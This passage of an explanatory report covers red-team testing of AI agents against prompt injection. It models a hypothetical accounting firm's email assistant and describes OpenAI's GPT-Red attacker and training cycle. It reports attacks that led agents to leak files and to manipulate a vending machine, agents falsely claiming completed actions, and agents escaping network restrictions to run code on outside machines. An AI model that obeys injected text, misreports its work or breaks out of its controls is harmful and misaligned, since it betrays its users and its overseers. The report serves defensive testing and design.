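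The long window always leads to about 13 times as many compromises as the short one, but the number that early discovery prevents ranges from almost none to more than 16. The firm therefore can't judge the value of early testing without some idea of who might want to attack it. At this volume, the 20 hostile emails a month assumed earlier would be one item in 3,000, far above the rates measured on the web or GitHub.

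The 5% success rate is uncertain too. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained injections, small models followed the injected text in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. At a 0.6% success rate, the 180-day figure in the middle row falls from 0.18 to about 0.02. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, one small, fast model carried out 19% of the GitHub attacks. Neither experiment used the full agent that an attacker would face in practice.

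Multiplying averages also ignores how long hostile web pages tend to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues found that two-thirds of the affected pages they could trace already contained an injection a year earlier. An assistant that checks the same sites every morning may therefore read one hostile text 180 times. If that text doesn't work on the assistant, most of the repeat readings add little risk.

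The average does not account for targeted attacks either. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance each year of attracting an attacker who practises on a copy of its assistant and then sends an email that works half the time. This adds about 0.025 expected compromises over 180 days, more than four times the figure based on the GitHub rate. For a firm with valuable client data, the chance of being targeted may matter more than the amount of hostile text in circulation.

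If each leak costs the firm $200,000 and one item in 100,000 is hostile, reducing the window from 180 to 14 days saves about $33,000 on average. At the GitHub attack rate, it saves about $1,000. A $10,000 test before launch would therefore pay for itself in the first case, but in the second only if it also saved enough on investigation and rework.

### What breach-cost surveys can't settle

Surveys of data breaches could provide a figure to replace the invented $200,000. The best known is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, for which the Ponemon Institute has interviewed breached companies. The report has repeatedly found that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost more on average than shorter ones.

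This is a correlation, and slow detection probably explains only part of it. A skilled attacker who moves through many systems is harder to detect and does more damage. Large companies have more places for an intruder to hide and more customers to notify. Faster detection would reduce some of these costs, but the difference in cost between long and short breaches can't show how much. IBM, like many sponsors of such surveys, sells security products and services, so it has an interest in the finding.

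The surveys also measure time from the intrusion, not from the day the weakness went live. If the accounting firm's weakness existed for 210 days and nobody attacked it, no breach survey would include the firm. An estimate based only on breached companies would therefore overstate the average cost of leaving a weakness in place.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare agents tested before launch with similar agents tested months later. The case for early testing rests instead on evidence that weaknesses can last, that attacks sometimes work, and that some costs grow with time. This evidence doesn't show how much money an early test saves or how much harm it prevents.

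Simply comparing companies that tested early with those that tested late could be misleading. Early testers probably take more care over permissions, which would make early testing look more effective than it is. They may also keep better logs and so discover more incidents, which would make it look less effective.

A useful study would recruit companies about to launch similar assistants and randomly assign each one to red-team testing either before launch or six months after. Every company would get the same testers for the same number of hours, and the same help with repairs. The researchers would save each assistant's configuration every week. When a weakness was discovered, they could attack the older versions to find out when it first appeared. They would record the length of each exposure window, any confirmed thefts, and the hours each company spent on repair, investigation and rework,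 with each counted separately.

Withholding tests from half the companies could be justified if there were too few testers to visit them all at once. But if the red team found a serious weakness that other participants were likely to share, it would have to warn them immediately. These warnings would shorten the windows in the late group, so the study would tend to underestimate the benefit of early testing.

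The study would also need to be large if it counted only real compromises. If early testing reduced the window from 180 days to 14, with one hostile item in 100,000 and a 5% success rate, the researchers would need roughly 50 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the GitHub attack rate, they would need about 1,800. Measuring exposure time and hours of work would require far fewer companies, because every company with a weakness would contribute data.

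### When an early test is wasted

A test is much less useful if the design changes soon afterwards. Suppose the accounting firm tests a January prototype that can only read and summarise mail, then lets it send mail in February. The January result can't show whether the finished assistant leaks files. Old results can also be a poor guide to how a new model behaves, as they were in Google's tests of Gemini.

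A $10,000 test that saves $33,000 if the design stays the same, and nothing if it changes, is worth buying as long as the chance of a change is below about 70%. That threshold depends on the assumed rate of attacks. A firm that expected to save only $1,000 would do better to wait even if the design were final, unless it had other reasons to test.

Some failures appear only after people start using an agent. No test at launch could have included the exact conversation that preceded the Cincinnati laboratory's unauthorised installation, though a more general test might have shown that the agent would ignore a refusal. Similarly, testers couldn't have tried to forge the hidden notes on GitHub before projects began to use them. Real use also shows which attacks to expect. A team that prepared only for data theft would miss attacks on filters, the kind Sublime Security sees most often.

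Finding a weakness early also saves nothing if nobody repairs it. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those reported in smaller, selected batches. The programmes also differed in other ways, such as how serious and valid their reports were, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. But a firm that buys a large automated test just before launch could receive hundreds of findings and still launch without fixing the most important one.

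The firm can get some of the benefits of real use without a long period of full exposure. It could first give the assistant to a few employees, with invented client files and no permission to send mail outside the company. Problems with everyday instructions would begin to appear, and a successful injection would expose little of value. Failures that depend on real clients, or on the ability to send mail outside the company, would still appear only after the full launch.

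## How often agents are tested, and what a regular programme involves

Outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone ran adversarial tests on an AI agent before its launch, because most companies publish little about their tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

| What the company has published | Agents, out of 30 |
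|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent as well as the underlying model | 4 |
| Evidence of testing by a third party | 3 |

Inviting outsiders to report weaknesses is much more common than publishing test results. A bug bounty can shorten the time a weakness remains open to attack, but it usually takes effect only after launch and may not cover prompt injection.

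A claim to have tested an agent is weaker evidence than a published result. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, had PacketLabs run a penetration test on its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Readers therefore can't tell whether the testers gave the agents hostile text or only examined the servers. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety test results for its Comet browser. Outside researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

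These counts cover only what companies publish, and a company may test every week without announcing it. Staufer and colleagues asked the developers to correct their entries, but only four gave substantive comments. The Index also over-represents large companies and popular products, and it doesn't show how often anyone repeats a test. A McKinsey survey that it cites found that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025, but neither source shows what share of companies attack their own agents before launch.

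Thirteen of the 30 products are platforms where customers set up their own agents. The developer can't foresee every customer's instructions and data, and customers can't inspect the model. If the accounting firm had built its email assistant on such a platform, the developer's test report wouldn't cover the finished assistant.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act and its data-protection law, the GDPR, contain binding duties to test. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks, are voluntary. OWASP released its list on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

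| Source | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (binding) | Carry out and document adversarial testing of the model | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems (binding) | Test before the system goes on the market, and make it resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
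| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data (binding) | Regularly test security measures, in proportion to the risk | Since 25 May 2018 |
| NIST profile | Anyone (voluntary) | Use red-team testing to assess resistance to attacks, including prompt injection | July 2024 |
| OWASP list | Anyone (voluntary) | Give agents only the autonomy they need | December 2025 |

Article 55 covers the largest models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The article concerns the model, so it doesn't require anyone to test the accounting firm's combination of prompt, tools and files.

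The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them. They take effect in 2027 for listed uses such as ranking job applicants, and in 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 9 and 15 of the Act require tests and resistance to attack, but set no interval for repeating a red-team test. An assistant that only handles an accounting firm's mail would probably not count as high-risk.

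For a firm in the EU, the GDPR is therefore the most relevant binding rule. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but clients' tax files contain personal data, and the firm would struggle to explain why it had never tested an assistant that can send those files to strangers.

The voluntary guidance is more specific about agents. NIST's work on agent hijacking advises testers to repeat attacks and keep devising new ones. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends working through OWASP's ten risks before deploying any agent. OWASP has a separate initiative on red-team testing. None of this guidance is legally binding, though a client could make it binding by writing it into a contract.

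### OpenAI's cycle of attack, retraining and retesting

OpenAI has described its testing cycle in some detail, beginning with the Atlas browser in December 2025. The automated attacker that found the resignation attack could read the simulated agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. When OpenAI retrained the browser's model, it gave priority to attacks that still worked. It also looked for ways to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. It then sent the retrained model to all Atlas users but published no attack success rates from before or after the change.

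A July 2026 paper gives more of the method. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a group of defending models. Each round has five steps:

1. Software takes an ordinary task, such as answering a question from stored files, and chooses a place for hostile text and a forbidden action.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
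3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing to work. Using several defenders encourages more varied attacks. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, a problem He and colleagues also found in other attack programs.

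OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It used the weaker half of one collection for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. Finally, it had GPT-Red attack the finished model in a replica of Gray Swan's Arena. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), also reports a result for direct injections.

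| Test | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the Arena replica | Under 4% |
| Held-back attacks, datasets and coding tasks | From 11% to almost 50% |

The held-back sets are the hardest test, and scoring errors may account for some of the failures on them. The results still show how misleading the 0.05% figure would be on its own. The Arena result has a different weakness, because the model had learned from the same attacker that then tested it. In Anthropic's benchmark, which doesn't depend on GPT-Red, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time.

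The cycle did greatly reduce one weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found that models could mistake hostile text for their own earlier reasoning. Attacks of this kind succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say when it found the weakness, so how long models were exposed is unknown. According to Wallace and colleagues, other researchers found the same kind of attack independently, so secrecy at OpenAI would not have kept it from attackers for long.

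GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item to sell at that price, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses. At the end of its account, new safeguards were still being tested and the repaired agent had not been retested.

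OpenAI has used such attackers to train each new model since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ), and new weaknesses have continued to appear. In September 2026 it disclosed attacks that made simulated agents copy hostile text into their own emails and files, and it planned to train future models against them (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injection was 97.13% in released results (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If that is a rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker making 15 attempts would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once.

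### A programme for the email assistant

The accounting firm can't train its own GPT-Red, but it can test the parts of the assistant that its vendor never sees. It could start by listing where hostile text might reach the assistant and what the assistant must never do. If it finds five entry points (email text, attachments, shared documents, calendar invitations and web pages) and six forbidden actions, four attacks for each of the 30 combinations would give it 120 test cases.

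Before launch, the firm runs each case several times on the exact version it plans to release, with the same permissions but invented clients. It also runs the user tasks without hostile text to measure how much ordinary work the assistant completes. It scores the results from the mail log rather than the assistant's replies, which may be false. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool for it.

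The firm holds back the 24 calendar cases from whoever writes the system prompt and filters. If the assistant resists about 95% of the other 96 cases but only 70% of the held-back cases, the repairs have probably made it resist particular attacks without making it much safer in general. Once the firm has used a held-back case to guide a repair, it moves that case to the ordinary suite and writes a new one.

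**Reruns after a change.** What the firm needs to rerun depends on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | The whole suite and all ordinary tasks |
| New tool | Every entry point, with harmful uses of the new tool as extra forbidden actions |
| New data source | Every forbidden action, with hostile text placed in the new source |
| No announced change | A small sample every week, in case the vendor has updated the product |

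Reruns mainly find weaknesses the accounting firm already knows how to look for, so every three months someone spends a few days inventing new attacks and adapting them to the assistant's responses. Bousetouane, who works for the testing-software developer ProofAgent.ai, argues that red-team testing often remains a one-off exercise unless people turn the findings into reusable tests. The firm would add each successful attack to its regression suite.

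The assistant's designers tend to test it with the same assumptions they used to build it, so the firm hires outside testers before launch and once a year afterwards. It also gives them an old version with a known weakness, without telling them which version it is. If they can't break the old version, their failure to break the current one is only weak evidence that its controls work.

The firm ranks each finding by severity, which depends on the harm it could cause, the number of attempts it needs, and whether anyone would notice or could undo the damage. If an email extracts a client file on the first attempt, the finding is critical and the firm doesn't launch until it has a fix. A fix for an email that makes a summary slightly too long can wait for the next update.

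A good average must not outweigh a critical finding. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores agents in four areas and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. But scores of 95, 95, 95 and 40 still combine to 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81. A separate rule therefore blocks release after a critical failure, however high the combined score. The system also treats missing evidence as a reason to block release.

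**Retesting after a repair.** The firm repeats the original attack, then variants that each change one feature, then the held-back set. It also reruns the ordinary tasks, since a repair that makes the assistant refuse all attachments would pass every test of attachment attacks. The finding stays open until these tests are done, and the firm records when the weakness went live, was found and was fixed. A year of these records would show whether the time between a weakness going live and being fixed was getting shorter.

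The firm decides in advance what will make it suspend the assistant's ability to send mail, such as a confirmed leak, a critical attack that works twice, or a mail log that has stopped recording. One named employee can order the suspension without a meeting. The assistant can still draft replies for employees to send, which makes suspension less disruptive and so easier to order.

The firm has to check that its product lets it stop a single agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied, although all four could run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

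### False blocks and other costs

The programme also takes working time, and not all of it goes into testing. Suppose preparation takes 60 hours, the quarterly attacks 80 hours a year, and the reruns 30. That makes 170 hours in the first year, not counting repairs and outside testers.

A filter added after a failed test could cost more, because it may block legitimate requests. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model chosen for Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents wrongly blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests in three samples representing production traffic. In the team's own benchmark, the guardrail blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages.

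If the accounting firm's filter had these error rates on 2,000 outside items a day, it would wrongly hold 20 or 74 of them daily. Checking and releasing those items at one minute each would take 83 or 308 hours over 250 working days. The higher figure is almost twice the time spent on testing. If one item in 100,000 is hostile, even the better filter would hold about 1,000 legitimate items for each hostile one that arrived.

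A stricter filter isn't always better. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their refined list of permitted ones, the filter caught slightly more bad messages, but false blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Uber chose a model that let through 15% of a general set of attacks over one that let through 7%, because the second was slower and blocked up to 4% of legitimate requests. These figures come from chat messages and exclude indirect injection, so the accounting firm would need to measure its own rates.

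It could do so by running the filter in what Uber calls shadow mode, which records what the filter would have blocked but blocks nothing. Employees then check the record for mistakes. The filter gives no protection in shadow mode, so the assistant should be limited to drafting until that mode ends.

Any change to the assistant can cause the filter to make mistakes again. If the firm gave the assistant a new tool for booking meetings, a filter written only for email might block every booking. Updating the filter's description of permitted work therefore belongs in the same procedure as rerunning the attacks.

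### Whether to put enforced controls first

Specialists disagree about how much of the firm's limited budget should go into behavioural controls. Those who favour enforced controls argue, as David C does, that the safest plan is to limit what a misled agent can do, because behavioural controls are bound to fail sometimes.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) develops this argument into a design. Software checks each planned action against the authority of everyone in the chain that requested it, and passes on no more authority than each of them has. A hostile email might persuade the accounting firm's assistant to send out a client file, but the email couldn't give the assistant permission to do so, which means the defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

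Enforced controls can fail too. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises OWASP's review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they ran code on 41 production machines. OWASP concluded that written instructions can't reliably contain agents, and recommended stronger network isolation and narrower access rights. That advice is reasonable, but the network restrictions the agents escaped were already an enforced control. In Jing's experiments, some commands also got past a deterministic gate. The accounting firm would therefore need to run adversarial tests on its mail-server rule as well as its assistant.

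The other reply is that a permission system can't check the content of actions the agent has to be able to take. It can't tell, for example, whether a message to a client contains the right figures, or whether a summary should have mentioned a deadline. Pal and colleagues add that fixed rules are hard to maintain across many different agents and often miss attacks that depend on context. But their own guardrail checks only the user's messages and the agent's final replies, so it wouldn't inspect the actions a misled agent takes in between.

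Tallam accepts that ordinary permission systems judge each request separately and can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Tallam proposes making the rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, once the firm's assistant had opened a confidential file, software could stop it from sending mail outside the firm for the rest of the session. This would prevent it from leaking copied figures as well as whole files, but also from answering a client's question about her own tax return. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, has tested the core of the design but not yet a full system on a live agent benchmark.

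The disagreement is therefore largely about how many serious harms a firm can describe in advance and how much useful work the resulting rules would prevent. It matters little for permissions nobody needs. If the assistant has never had a reason to delete mail, the firm can remove that permission without losing any useful work, and a short test can confirm that it is gone. Although OpenAI has invested in training, it similarly recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account.

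The firm has to compare individual controls for the permissions the assistant does need. Suppose it has 40 hours to spend on outgoing mail. A rule that holds every message with a client file until an employee approves it might take five hours to set up and test. If the assistant sends 30 such messages a day and each approval takes a minute, approvals will take another 125 hours a year, and tired employees may stop reading what they approve. The firm could spend the remaining 35 hours attacking the assistant and the approval screen, then use the results to decide whether to keep the rule for every client file or only for new recipients.
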